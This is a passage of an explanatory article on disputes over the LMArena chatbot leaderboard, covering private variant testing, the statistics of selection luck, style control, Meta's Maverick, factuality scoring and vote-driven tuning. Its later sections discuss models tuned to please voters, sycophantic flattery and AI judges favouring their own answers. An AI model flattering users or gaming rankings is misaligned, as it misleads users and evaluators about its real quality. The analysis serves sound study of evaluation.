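Most of this disagreement comes from definitions. In the version of the paper dated 12 May 2025, the 8.8% covers 41 "fully open-source" models, which have permissive licences such as Apache or MIT. Anyone can download the weights of Llama and Google's Gemma, but their licences are more restrictive, so the paper counts them in a separate group of 83 "open-weight" models, which had 29.7% of the data. Together, the two groups had 38.5%, close to Arena's figure.

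Arena was right that 8.8% is misleading as a figure for all open models. But adding the open-weight models does not remove the imbalance:

| Type of model | Number of models | Estimated share of data | Average share per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | 119 | 61.4% | 0.52% |
| Open-weight | 83 | 29.7% | 0.36% |
| Fully open-source | 41 | 8.8% | 0.21% |

On average, a proprietary model received about 1.4 times as much data as an open-weight one and 2.4 times as much as a fully open-source one. These averages and the number of proprietary models are calculated from the paper's totals. The averages do not show that Arena treated similar models differently, because some models were better than others or stayed in battles for longer.

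The complaint about private testing also does not follow the division between proprietary and open models. Meta, which tested the most variants, releases its models' weights. Cohere blurred the distinction on its project page for the study by attributing 62.8% of the data to proprietary developers, when the paper gives that figure as the combined share of OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic.

LMArena said that it showed the best models more often, regardless of who made them, to give users a better experience, and that its policy described this. Singh and colleagues argued that the sampling they observed was inconsistent with that policy.

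The most striking comparison in "The Leaderboard Illusion" is between Google and OpenAI, which each had a model that appeared in 34% of a day's battles, and Reka, whose highest figure was 3.3%. These figures exaggerate the usual difference. OpenAI's came from 34 appearances in 100 sampled battles on 28 February 2025, so chance alone could have moved it by about nine percentage points in either direction. The paper also uses the highest daily figure for any of a developer's models. Google had 25 models in the main sample and Reka had one, so Google had many more chances of a high figure. The paper criticises the same kind of selection in Arena scores.

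The difference between 34% and 3% is still too large to be due to chance. Part of it may have been justified, because OpenAI's model was GPT-4.5, whose label is dated one day before the sample. A new model has few votes, so the critics' preferred rule would also show it more often. But under that rule, the extra battles would stop once the score was reasonably certain. Arena favors strong models, so their developers get more data for as long as the models stay near the top.

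The paper estimates how many requests reached each developer, but not what the developer did with them, so it shows only that some developers had more data available to use. Cohere itself had collected 567,319 entries from Arena through its API, and its researchers used some of them to study repeated prompts.

### How the paper changed

Arena said it was working productively with the authors to amend the disputed claims. The abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* for NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, has some changes but does not weaken the main accusation.

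The clearest correction was to the description of the training experiment. The May abstract reported relative gains of up to 112% "on the arena distribution", which readers could have taken to mean battles on the live site. Arena objected that the experiment had used Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI model as the judge, and the NeurIPS abstract now names that test.

It also removes the names of Meta, Google and OpenAI, and describes Meta only as one provider that tested 27 private variants "before making one model public at the second position on the leaderboard". This is less accurate than the original wording, because Meta published the second-placed variant's score but did not release the variant, and the audit did not establish that all 27 were candidates for that place.

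Singh and colleagues continued to call the testing practices "undisclosed", despite Arena's point about the 2024 policy. In their conference slides, they repeated all four of their main findings, on private testing, unequal data, the risk of tuning models to Arena, and the retirement of models. NeurIPS accepted the paper, which means that reviewers considered it a worthwhile contribution, but acceptance does not settle who was right about each disputed number.

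### The interests on both sides

Cohere sells language models and competes with the companies that "The Leaderboard Illusion" criticises. The paper discloses that some of its authors had entered models on Arena and that their experience with Aya Expanse prompted the study. Some of the paper's proposals would also help Cohere. A limit of three private variants would have restricted Meta far more than Cohere, and retiring models at equal rates would protect open-weight models, which include Cohere's entries. Noah Smith, one of the authors from outside Cohere, works at the Allen Institute for AI, which also enters models.

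These interests are a reason to check the evidence. The authors made some of that possible by publishing the labels, the number of identifying replies and examples of the models' answers, and by inviting developers to correct mistakes. Their claims about what Arena told Cohere in November 2024 are harder to verify because the discussions were private.

Arena had its own reputation to defend, and its founders announced a company in the same month the paper appeared. The company needs users to trust its rankings, but it also needs developers to supply models, including unreleased ones, and to keep citing their scores. Strict limits on private testing or compulsory publication might make developers less willing to take part, so Arena has a reason to prefer generous testing rules, even if it applies them equally to everyone.

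## How many points does picking the best of several variants add?

Singh and colleagues, who criticized the leaderboard, wrote that testing ten variants could raise a developer's best score by about 100 points. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests. The estimates differ because Singh and colleagues simulated variants that differed in quality, while LMArena simulated identical ones, for which any gain would be due to luck.

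### Why the highest score is usually too high

A variant's true score is the score it would settle at with unlimited votes, and its Arena score differs from this by a chance error. The highest of several scores tends to have a positive error, because a positive error makes a variant more likely to score highest.

The paper by Singh and colleagues includes a short proof. Let F(x) be the probability that one variant's estimated score is no higher than x. If N variants have the same true score and independent errors, the highest score is no higher than x only when all N scores are, which has probability F(x)^N. The expected gain from picking the highest is then

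E[highest] − E[single] = ∫ (F(x) − F(x)^N) dx

Raising a number between 0 and 1 to a higher power makes it smaller, so F(x)^N is less than F(x) wherever F(x) is between 0 and 1, and the integral is positive. Picking the best of N variants therefore raises the expected score whenever there are at least two variants and their scores vary.

The proof does not show how large the gain is. With thousands of votes, the errors closely follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), and the integral reduces to

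expected gain = e_N × σ

σ is the standard deviation of the scores, a measure of how widely they spread around their average. The factor e_N is the expected highest value among N draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50.

The gain depends much more on σ than on N. Doubling the spread of the scores doubles the gain, but going from 10 variants to 20 raises it by only about a fifth. Estimating how much selection adds therefore requires knowing how much the scores vary and why.

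### How much luck can add

For identical variants, all the variation comes from the votes. Suppose a variant has n battles against equally strong opponents, and none ends in a tie. Its share of wins then has a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 1/(2√n). With 3,000 votes, this is 0.91 percentage points. Near an even match, one percentage point of wins is worth about 7 points on Arena's scale, so the standard error of the score is about 6.3 points. In general,

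standard error ≈ 347 / √n

Multiplying this by e_N gives the expected luck in the highest score:

| Identical variants tested | Expected luck, 1,000 votes each | Expected luck, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

These are averages, and a developer could be luckier. With 27 identical variants and 3,000 votes each, the highest score would exceed the true one by more than 18 points about one time in 20, or by more than 32 points if each variant had only 1,000 votes.

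A gain of 13 points would hardly matter to a user, since it corresponds to a win rate of 51.9% against an equally good model. But in the crowded middle of Arena's November 2026 table, gaining 13 points by luck would have moved a model up more than 18 places.

The calculation assumes that one variant's luck is independent of another's. That is a reasonable approximation on Arena, where different users test each variant with different prompts, but a poor one for a fixed test, because variants of the same base model tend to get the same questions right. Yang and Chen (2026) studied this case in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, asking how large a lead counts as statistical evidence when a developer may have picked its entry from several hidden variants. In their examples, 27 related variants required the same threshold as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending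 on how strongly the variants' scores were correlated.

That correlation is hard to guess, even for closely related models. Yang and Chen trained five variants of a small Qwen model and tested them on general knowledge and school mathematics. With all the questions pooled, the variants' results had a correlation of 0.90. But the overall score gave the two subjects equal weight, and the much shorter mathematics test produced 91% of the random variation in that score. The variants agreed less in mathematics, so the correlation between their overall scores was only 0.46. Picking the best variant could therefore add more points through luck than the 0.90 correlation suggested.

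### The critics' simulation

Singh and colleagues simulated every number of variants from 1 to 50. In each run, they drew a true score for every variant from a normal distribution with a mean of 1,200 and kept the highest. They averaged the results of 100 runs for each number of variants.

Their paper gives two inconsistent results. The summary puts the gain at about 100 points for 10 variants, but the appendix puts it at 50 points for 20. More variants should produce a higher maximum, so the two figures cannot describe the same distribution. By the formula above, a gain of 100 points from 10 variants requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, while a gain of 50 from 20 requires about 27. Chance cannot explain the discrepancy, because averaging 100 simulation runs leaves an error of only a few points. The smaller figure looks like a correction that they did not carry over to the summary.

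The description of the simulation gives the mean of 1,200 but not the standard deviation, which determines the result. A worked example in the appendix uses 20 points, but only as an illustration. For 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, the authors calculate a gain of about 56 points. This is too high because they replace e_N with √(2 ln N), an approximation that overstates the gain when N is this small. The exact factor gives 47 points.

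A more basic problem is that the simulation includes no votes. It draws the variants' true scores and keeps the highest, so the selected variant really is the best and its score is accurate. The simulation shows that a developer with many different candidates is likely to have a good one, but not that the good one's score is inflated.

The same applies to a second simulation, in which a weaker family of models overtakes a stronger one. Suppose the variants in family A have an average true score of 1,200 and those in family B average 1,220, both with a standard deviation of 20. If A's developer enters the best of ten variants and B's developer enters one at random, A's entry should score about 1,231 and B's about 1,220. Readers would be wrong to conclude that A's developer generally makes better models, but if both developers release the variants they entered, users would prefer A's.

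### Arena's objections

LMArena's main technical objection, in *Feedback on Figure 7* (named after the critics' graph of the first simulation), was that the result depended entirely on a spread the critics had chosen arbitrarily. The objection is correct, and the two inconsistent gains in the paper show how much the choice of spread matters.

LMArena also objected that the critics had drawn scores from a normal distribution instead of fitting the Bradley-Terry model to battles. This objection matters less because the error in a Bradley-Terry score based on thousands of votes is nearly normal. Drawing from a normal distribution therefore works well if the standard deviation is right.

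LMArena ran its own simulation, which started from real Arena data and entered the same model many times. It reported a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, a figure still on Arena's website in August 2026. The table above gives 14 points for the same case, but it assumes that no battle ends in a tie. A tie adds less random variation than a win or a loss. If 30% of battles were ties, the expected gain would fall to about 12 points, close to LMArena's result.

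The critics also calculate the gain for identical variants, where it comes from luck alone. Their appendix gives 17.7 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. This is only about seven points more than LMArena's figure, and most of the difference comes from the approximation for e_N. When LMArena said the effect was an order of magnitude smaller than the critics claimed, it was comparing its result for identical models with their result for different ones.

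According to *Feedback on Figure 7*, luck increases with the logarithm of the number of variants and decreases with the number of battles. For independent, normally distributed errors, the standard approximation is

luck ≈ C × √(ln N / n)

where C is a constant, about 490 on Arena's scale if all votes are decisive. Because of the square root, a developer needs four times as many votes to halve the luck. LMArena called the effect tiny, which is fair for a win rate but less so for a rank.

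LMArena's final objection was that Singh and colleagues had mixed up luck with real differences between variants, and it did not regard the real differences as a problem. Singh and colleagues count the chosen variant's whole lead over the developer's average variant as bias, including the part that comes from choosing a better model. LMArena counts only the difference between the chosen variant's published score and its true score. LMArena's definition is more useful to someone deciding whether to use that variant, while Singh and colleagues' definition is more relevant to someone judging the developer's ability from one published result.

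### How fresh votes remove the luck

If the chosen variant stays in battles, its new votes are as likely to be unlucky as lucky. Arena can mix the new votes with the old ones, in which case the early luck gradually becomes less important:

remaining luck = initial luck × old votes / (old votes + new votes)

A variant that gained 13 points from luck in its first 3,000 votes would keep about 6.5 of them at 6,000 votes and about 1.3 at 30,000, so a preliminary score can still contain most of the original luck. Arena could remove the luck immediately by dropping the votes the developer used to choose the variant, but the score would then be less precise until enough new votes came in.

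In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) showed the value of fresh data using 14 fixed tests of language models. They split each test in half at random, ranked the models on one half and then scored them on the other. Over 200 splits of each test, the top-ranked model's scores on the two halves differed by an average of 2.38 percentage points.

They also developed a way to estimate the luck in the top score without fresh questions. Their program repeatedly draws a smaller random sample of the existing questions, ranks all the models on it and records how far the winner's score on the sample exceeds its score on the whole test. It then scales the average excess down to match the full number of questions. In the split tests, this correction reduced the error in the top score to 0.73 percentage points.

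Even without private testing, ranking public models by score favors lucky ones, so the model in first place has probably been luckier than average. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks, two of 173 models tied for first place with 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimated that this score was 0.9 percentage points too high. The record rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the estimated effect of luck.

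Arena could adapt the method by drawing random samples of battles. This would correct for luck among the models on its public list, but not for selection among private variants unless Arena also included those variants' battles.

### Splitting a lead into luck and real difference

Real variants differ in quality and also have random errors in their scores. If both follow normal distributions, the expected lead of the highest-scoring variant over the average variant is

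expected lead = e_N × √(σ_true² + σ_noise²)

where σ_true is the standard deviation of the true scores and σ_noise is the standard error from the votes. Luck accounts for this share of the lead:

share due to luck = σ_noise² / (σ_true² + σ_noise²)

Suppose a developer tests 27 variants with 3,000 votes each, and their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. Sampling error adds a standard deviation of 6.3 points, so the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(20² + 6.3²), or about 21 points. The top-scoring variant should then lead the average variant by about 42 points, of which about 4 (9%) are luck and the other 38 are a real difference.

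| Standard deviation of true scores | Winner's expected lead | Part due to luck | Real part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (identical variants) | 13 points | 13 points | 0 points |
| 5 points | 16 points | 10 points | 6 points |
| 10 points | 24 points | 7 points | 17 points |
| 20 points | 42 points | 4 points | 38 points |
| 40 points | 81 points | 2 points | 79 points |

As the real differences between variants increase, the winner's lead grows but luck adds less to it. A few lucky votes can decide which variant comes first when they are almost equal, but when they differ widely, the best one usually wins even if it is somewhat unlucky. So the critics and LMArena can both be right: picking the best of many variants can add dozens of points, with very few of them due to luck.

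There is little public evidence about how much variants really differ. In December 2023, Arena listed four chat models built on Mistral 7B, with scores spanning 38 points. Four draws from a normal distribution would typically span that range if the standard deviation were about 18. A standard deviation of 20 is therefore plausible, although different developers made those models and their scores included some luck. One company's candidates for a single launch might be more alike, or the company might deliberately make them very different.

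How well the published score describes the model users get also depends on which variant the developer releases. In the example with a standard deviation of 20, suppose the average variant has a true score of 1,400. The winner would have a published score of about 1,442 and a true score of about 1,438. If the developer releases the winner, users get a model about 38 points better than the average variant, and new votes would lower its score by only about four points. If the developer releases an average variant instead, the advertised score is about 42 points above the released model's true score.

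The formula assumes a fixed group of variants, all made before the developer saw any results. But a developer can also use one round of votes to decide how to train the next variants. The later variants may then have higher true scores than the earlier ones, so the number of variants alone no longer predicts the gain. Yang and Chen exclude such cases from their method for the same reason.

### The experiments with Aya Vision

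In March 2025, Singh and colleagues tested the effect on Arena itself with Cohere's Aya Vision, a family of models that answer questions about images. They first entered the same 8-billion-parameter model twice, without telling Arena the entries were identical. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. They took this as evidence that a developer could gain an advantage even by testing identical models.

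LMArena replied that the paper had left out the confidence intervals. It gave the scores as 1,069 plus or minus 27 and 1,054 plus or minus about 20. The reply doesn't explain why its lower score differs from the paper's by two points, but the difference is too small to matter.

It is better to test the difference directly than to check whether the intervals overlap, because they can overlap even when the difference is not due to chance. Dividing half the width of a 95% interval by 1.96 gives the standard error, which is about 14 points for the first entry and 10 for the second. The standard error of the difference is √(14² + 10²), or about 17 points. The observed difference is also 17 points, about what chance alone would produce. Two identical models would end up at least that far apart in about a third of such experiments.

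The result is still a fair example of selection, since a developer could have published the higher score. The two scores averaged 1,060.5, so publishing the higher one would have gained 8.5 points over the average, half the difference between the entries. The wide intervals also suggest that each entry had far fewer than 3,000 votes, perhaps 600 for one and 1,200 for the other, which leaves more room for luck.

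In the second experiment, the authors entered two different variants of the 32-billion-parameter model. Both had been serious candidates for release, and each did slightly better than the other on some internal tests. One scored 1,097 and the other 1,059, and nine other models ranked between them. A gap of 38 points means the first should win about 55% of its battles against the second.

LMArena's reply gives no intervals for this pair. If the intervals were similar to those of the smaller model, the difference would be 2.2 standard errors, and two equal models would differ by at least that much in about 3% of experiments. That would be reasonable but not strong evidence of a real difference. If both scores were uncertain by 27 points, the difference would fall just short of the usual 5% threshold. The paper describes the two scores as "the extreme ends of the scores obtained", so this difference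 may be larger than usual for such variants.

The experiments include only two pairs, too few to show how much selection typically adds on Arena. The identical pair is consistent with LMArena's account of luck. The other pair suggests that final candidates can differ by more than luck, but it gives only a rough idea of how much.

### Why luck cannot explain Maverick's gap

Luck could account for only a small part of Maverick's 144-point gap. Even if all of Meta's 27 private variants had been identical copies of Maverick with only 1,000 votes each, the highest score would have been about 22 points above the model's true score on average, and more than 32 points above it only 5% of the time. For luck alone to add 144 points on average, Meta would have had to pick the highest scorer after about two dozen votes per variant.

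Choosing from a group of ordinary variants does not explain the 144-point gap well either. If the variants' true scores had a standard deviation of 20 points and each variant received 3,000 votes, the best of 27 should score about 84 points above the worst. Even if Meta had published the best score and released the worst variant, about 60 points would remain unexplained. For the best variant to lead the average one by 144 points, the scores would need a standard deviation of about 72, and nearly all of that variation would have to come from real differences between the variants.

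Deliberate tuning, which Zuckerberg acknowledged, is a better explanation than luck. Private testing may have helped mainly by showing Meta which kinds of tuning voters liked, a benefit that a calculation of luck does not capture.

### Which data would settle the size of the effect

Arena could answer most of the remaining questions with data it has already collected. For each launch, it would need to publish every private variant's score, vote count and standard error. Researchers could then estimate how much the variants really differ by subtracting the variance due to votes from the total variance. For example, if 27 scores had a standard deviation of 21 points and standard errors of 6.3, the true scores would have a standard deviation of about √(21² − 6.3²), or 20 points.

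The number of variants alone would not be enough to estimate how many points selection added, and it could mislead if the developer used early results to train later variants. Yang and Chen recommend that leaderboards also obtain a record of how the developer settled its list of candidates before seeing any scores. Dates for each variant would help distinguish one large test from several rounds of tuning.

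Arena could measure luck more directly by publishing separate scores for the votes before and after a release. If the variant stayed the same, the average drop between the two scores would show how many points luck had added through selection. One model would not be enough, because with 3,000 votes in each period, the difference between its two scores would have a standard error of about 9 points, and Arena could easily miss a drop of 13. Averaging over 20 launches would reduce the standard error to about 2 points, enough to detect a drop of 13 clearly and a drop of 4 just barely.

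Scores can also change because users ask different questions or new competitors arrive. Researchers would therefore need to compare the privately tested models with models that developers entered only once. If both groups' scores fell by the same amount, selection would not be the cause.

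## Does tuning for votes make a better model or only a better-liked one?

LMArena and its critics give opposite answers. LMArena wrote that any non-trivial gain in Arena score "has to come from substantial model improvements". By this reasoning, luck adds only a few points, so a model that gains many more must be giving answers that people prefer. Singh and colleagues argue that developers can fit a model to the voters and prompts of one website without making it better in general.

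Arena's prompts are unusual in some ways. When Singh and colleagues wrote, Arena limited prompts to 12,000 characters, roughly 2,000 words, so users couldn't paste in a long report. Software developers were also overrepresented among its users, which may explain the many puzzles and mathematics problems. A sample of 33,000 conversations that Arena released included dozens of questions about Star Trek and none that mentioned Chaucer.

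Part of the disagreement is about what "better" means. If a better model is one that people prefer, Arena's ranking is correct by definition. If it also has to be more accurate, or more useful to people who never visit Arena, someone has to measure those qualities separately.

### How style control works

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control, a method meant to separate the content of an answer from its presentation. Arena's researchers adapted it from a standard statistical technique that others had already used in testing language models. They wanted to explain why GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked so high and why Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than their reputation suggested.

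The ordinary Bradley-Terry calculation explains each vote by the strengths of the two models alone. Style control adds four terms, for the length of an answer and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Here β is a model's strength, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. Multiplying a difference in β by about 174 converts it to points on Arena's scale. Each z measures how much the two answers differ in one feature, and the matching γ measures how strongly that difference affects votes. For length, the calculation starts from

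(length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B)

Dividing by the total makes the difference relative. A gap of 20 tokens gives 0.02 when the answers are 520 and 500 tokens long, but 0.33 when they are 40 and 20. LMSYS then rescaled the four features so that their γ values would be comparable.

The program fits every β and γ together, using all the battles. If longer answers tend to win regardless of which model wrote them, the length term accounts for that advantage. Each model's β is then its style-controlled score.

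Length mattered far more than formatting. Its coefficient was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit of z is one standard deviation, being one standard deviation longer is worth about 43 points, enough to raise the win rate in an even match from 50% to 56%. The same advantage in lists is worth about 5 points.

The adjustment changed some ranks considerably. GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and xAI's Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

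LMSYS acknowledged that the analysis is observational, since it uses whatever answers the models happened to give. A worked explanation of a hard problem may be both longer and more likely to be right, in which case style control takes away credit the model deserved. LMSYS hoped to run randomised trials instead. In such a trial, voters could see the same content with and without formatting, so any difference in votes would come from the formatting.

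### The experimental Maverick under style control

The experimental variant of Maverick fell from second place to fifth with style control switched on, according to The Decoder. Its score dropped from 1,417 to 1,307, but the 110-point difference doesn't measure how much style was worth, because the adjustment also changes the other models' scores.

Length and formatting therefore helped the variant, but it still ranked above almost every other model when their effect was removed. Either its answers also had better content, or voters liked something that the four features don't capture.

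Those features don't include tone, flattery or enthusiasm. If a model shows an unmeasured trait in nearly every answer, the regression cannot separate that trait's effect from the model's strength and includes it in β. For example, if a model praised each user's question, its adjusted score would still include the votes won by the praise.

Style control also assumes that a style feature has the same effect for every model and every request. A user who wants a bedtime story may welcome a long answer that would annoy someone asking for a telephone code, but the regression applies the same γ to both votes.

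### What the published battles contained

In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) took the experimental variant's answers from the roughly 2,000 battles that Arena published and gave the same prompts to the released model. They then used an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait.

They calculate a measure they call strength, which is the share of pairs in which the experimental model's answer showed more of the trait, minus the share in which the released model's answer did. It runs from −1 to 1.

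| Trait | Strength for the experimental variant |
|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.97 |
| More bold and italic text | 0.96 |
| More enthusiastic tone | 0.95 |
| Engages more actively with the user | 0.95 |
| More personal pronouns | 0.94 |
| Follows the requested output format more strictly | −0.14 |
| More formal language | −0.37 |
| More concise | −0.75 |

A strength of 0.95 means the experimental variant was more enthusiastic in at least 95% of pairs. Meta's tuning had changed the model's manner on almost every request.

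The longer answer was nearly always also the bolder, warmer and more enthusiastic one, so comparing the two variants cannot show which of these traits won the votes.

The result for output format suggests that the tuning had a drawback. If someone asks for a plain list of names so that a program can read it, an answer with a cheerful introduction may be useless. But the difference was modest, and many requests specify no format.

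Surge AI, a data-labelling company, gives an extreme example of the variant's style. When asked what time it was, Maverick replied with bullet points, bold text and emoji but did not answer the question.

Surge AI also examined 500 votes from the leaderboard as a whole and disagreed with 52% of them. In one battle, the winning answer stated that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has a little over half the area, which the losing answer got right. In another, the winning answer misplaced a line from *The Wizard of Oz* that the losing answer placed correctly.

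The examples show that confident wrong answers can win, but the 52% is hard to accept as a general error rate. Voters who clicked at random would disagree with a careful judge about half the time, so a 52% error rate would mean that votes carry no information about quality. Arena's founders reported in 2024 that votes agreed well with expert raters. Surge AI also has a commercial interest, because it sells evaluation by selected workers as an alternative to volunteers.

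### How much enthusiasm and emoji help

In April 2025, the month Llama 4 launched, Arena's researchers extended style control to tone. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues had an AI model sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. They then added tone and emoji count to the regression.

| Feature | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.238 |
| Headings | 0.029 |
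| Lists | 0.020 |
| Bold text | 0.014 |
| Emoji | −0.004 |
| Very positive tone | 0.029 |
| Positive tone | 0.015 |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 |
| Negative tone | −0.043 |
| Very negative tone | −0.003 |

With these features included, the experimental Maverick and Grok-3 dropped in rank, while Claude 3.7 rose. The adjustment also covered length and formatting, so Maverick's drop cannot be attributed to tone alone.

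Before any adjustment, very positive answers won 64% of their battles against neutral ones. Tone has a much smaller coefficient than length in the regression, probably because enthusiastic answers also tend to be longer and more heavily formatted. When Chen and colleagues removed length and formatting from the regression, the coefficient for very positive answers rose from 0.029 to 0.042.

Emoji had almost no effect of their own. This contradicts the popular advice, repeated by Surge AI, that adding emoji wins votes. Maverick's emoji may have just accompanied the length and warmth that won votes.

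Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that some users had asked the chatbot to insult them for fun and rewarded it for doing so. In those battles, the user had requested the harsh tone, so removing its effect would also remove part of the answer's quality. The same can be true of warmth when someone asks for encouragement.

The extended adjustment measures some traits, such as cheerfulness, but not others that voters may like, such as flattery and overconfidence.

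### The experiment with Arena training data

Singh and colleagues tested directly what training on Arena data does to a model. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter base model from Cohere three times, with the same number of steps and settings. Samples from Arena battles made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training data. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instruction-following, multilingual, mathematics and programming examples.

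They then tested all three variants on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts that Arena's researchers had selected from real users' requests. GPT-4o compared each variant's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
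| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, from 23.5% to 49.9%. On 500 prompts, chance would normally move such a figure by about four percentage points at most, so the gain is real on that test. If the win rates came from Arena battles, the improvement would equal about 200 rating points.

These results came from an AI judge, however, and LMArena replied that the experiment was therefore no evidence about gains on Arena itself. The critics had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But a high correlation across models trained in various ways may not hold for a model trained on Arena data.

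AI judges are also biased. Findeis and colleagues analysed 10,000 pairs of answers that experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo had all judged. All three tended to prefer the more verbose answer, with a strength of 0.30 to 0.32 for experts, 0.37 for non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. *Style Outweighs Substance* found no correlation between AI judges' preferences and more concrete measures of a model's behaviour. In September 2026, Arena reported that AI judges preferred their own answers 70% more often than people did. This self-preference matters less here because GPT-4o was judging two other companies' models.

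LMArena's objection therefore limits what the experiment can show about Arena scores. But LMArena's argument that a large gain must reflect a substantial improvement also needs evidence from outside Arena, and the training produced no such improvement on MMLU.

But MMLU is a weak test of that argument. A model learns most of its general knowledge in pretraining, and all three variants had the same pretraining. A variant could become much better at explaining a contract or planning a trip without answering more multiple-choice questions correctly.

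The MMLU results are not a clear sign of overfitting either. Singh and colleagues define overfitting as doing well on familiar material and worse on unfamiliar material. The variant with the most Arena data scored only 0.6 percentage points lower than the variant with none, and it scored higher than the variant with 30%.

The gain on ArenaHard may have come from learning to answer real people's requests, which were perhaps too rare in the other training data. To test this, the researchers could train a fourth variant on conversations from a different chat service. If it improved as much on ArenaHard, the benefit would come from realistic requests in general rather than the habits of Arena's users.

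### Whether voters prefer accurate answers

Arena's voters favour accuracy to some extent. Findeis and colleagues analysed 10,000 English conversations from the summer of 2024 in the same way as the Maverick battles, but compared the voters' choices with the AI judge's. Factual correctness had a strength of 0.11, somewhat below structured formatting (0.17) and verbosity (0.16). Confident statements had a strength of 0.10, and admitting limitations or uncertainty had −0.05.

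The 0.11 may understate how much voters care about correctness. When both answers are right or both are wrong, voters cannot reward the more accurate one, so these pairs pull the figure towards zero. On the other hand, the AI judge may have missed some of the same errors as the voters. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and AI models to judge answers with deliberate flaws, and reported a worrying bias in how they rated factual errors.

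On 14 July 2026, Arena (2026) launched an optional ranking that combines votes with the accuracy of the answers. An AI system extracts claims that it can check on the web, such as a president's age, and leaves out opinions. Search agents then estimate the probability that each claim is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins the factual comparison, and a larger margin counts as a stronger win.

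Arena then finds the scores that fit both kinds of result, by minimising

(1 − w) × error on votes + w × error on factual comparisons

plus a small technical term. The weight w is 25%, enough in Arena's view to keep inaccurate models from the top of the list. Style control has to guess from an answer's appearance how far presentation influenced the vote, whereas the factual ranking looks for the errors themselves.

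By the launch, Arena had checked more than 1.3 million claims from about 130,000 text battles and rated 87% of them true. The average answer contained five claims. If errors were independent, about half of five-claim answers would include at least one false claim (1 − 0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50). Errors probably cluster in certain answers, which would make the actual share lower, but a voter who checks nothing will still often see false claims.

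Arena found only a weak positive correlation between models' preference scores and their factual scores, and called the two "largely orthogonal". Most of the models voters liked best lost points as the weight on facts increased. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply, while models from OpenAI and xAI rose or stayed level.

These falls do not show that pleasing voters makes a model less accurate. When two measures are only weakly related, the leaders on one will usually be closer to average on the other.

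Over time, preference scores rose for nearly all developers, but Arena found that only OpenAI had also steadily improved its models' accuracy. Google's most factual models were still the Gemini 2.5 series, even though it had released newer ones. Higher Arena scores therefore often came without better factual accuracy. They may have reflected other real improvements, such as clearer explanations or better code, which a check of factual claims would largely miss.

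A factual score doesn't measure usefulness either. An answer with nine true claims and one false one averages 90%, so it scores lower than an answer with a single true claim. An answer with no claims ties with a truthful one. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) calls the checking "very pedantic" and notes that the easiest way to avoid errors is to say nothing. Arena therefore leaves most of the weight on the votes.

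### Flattery

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is a particular risk of tuning for approval. Arena users vote on answers to their own prompts, so someone with a mistaken belief may prefer the answer that agrees with it, and someone who submits a poem may prefer the answer that calls it brilliant.

Users usually vote after one or two answers, before they have had time to act on bad advice or grow tired of praise. A trait can therefore win votes and still make a product worse. Findeis and colleagues recount that OpenAI withdrew a version of the model behind ChatGPT because it flattered users and agreed with them too much.

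None of Arena's adjustments would reliably catch this. Style control does not adjust for flattery, and the tone categories do not separate sincere encouragement from empty praise. The factual check would catch an answer that confirmed a user's false belief about a date, but not one that overpraised a poem, because praise is an opinion.

The analysis of the Maverick battles showed that the experimental variant was more enthusiastic and engaging. An enthusiastic model can still correct a user's mistakes, so this doesn't prove that the variant was sycophantic. A direct test would give both variants prompts containing false assumptions or weak work and compare how often each objected.

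### Evidence that would settle the question

The cleanest test would compare the two Maverick variants on Arena, on independent tasks and in everyday use. Arena has effectively made the first comparison, and the experimental variant won by a wide margin. Only Meta can run the other two in full, because it has not released that variant's weights.

Outsiders could still check the accuracy of the answers that Arena published. Findeis and colleagues have already collected the released model's answers to the same prompts, and Arena has a working method for checking claims. With about 2,000 answers from each variant and error rates near Arena's average, the difference in accuracy would have a standard error of about one percentage point, so a difference of three points would be clear. This would hold even if the claims within each answer were all true or all false.

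The best independent tasks are ones where presentation cannot affect the result: programs that must run, mathematics problems with known answers, and instructions that a computer can check. They should include long documents and other requests that are rare on Arena.

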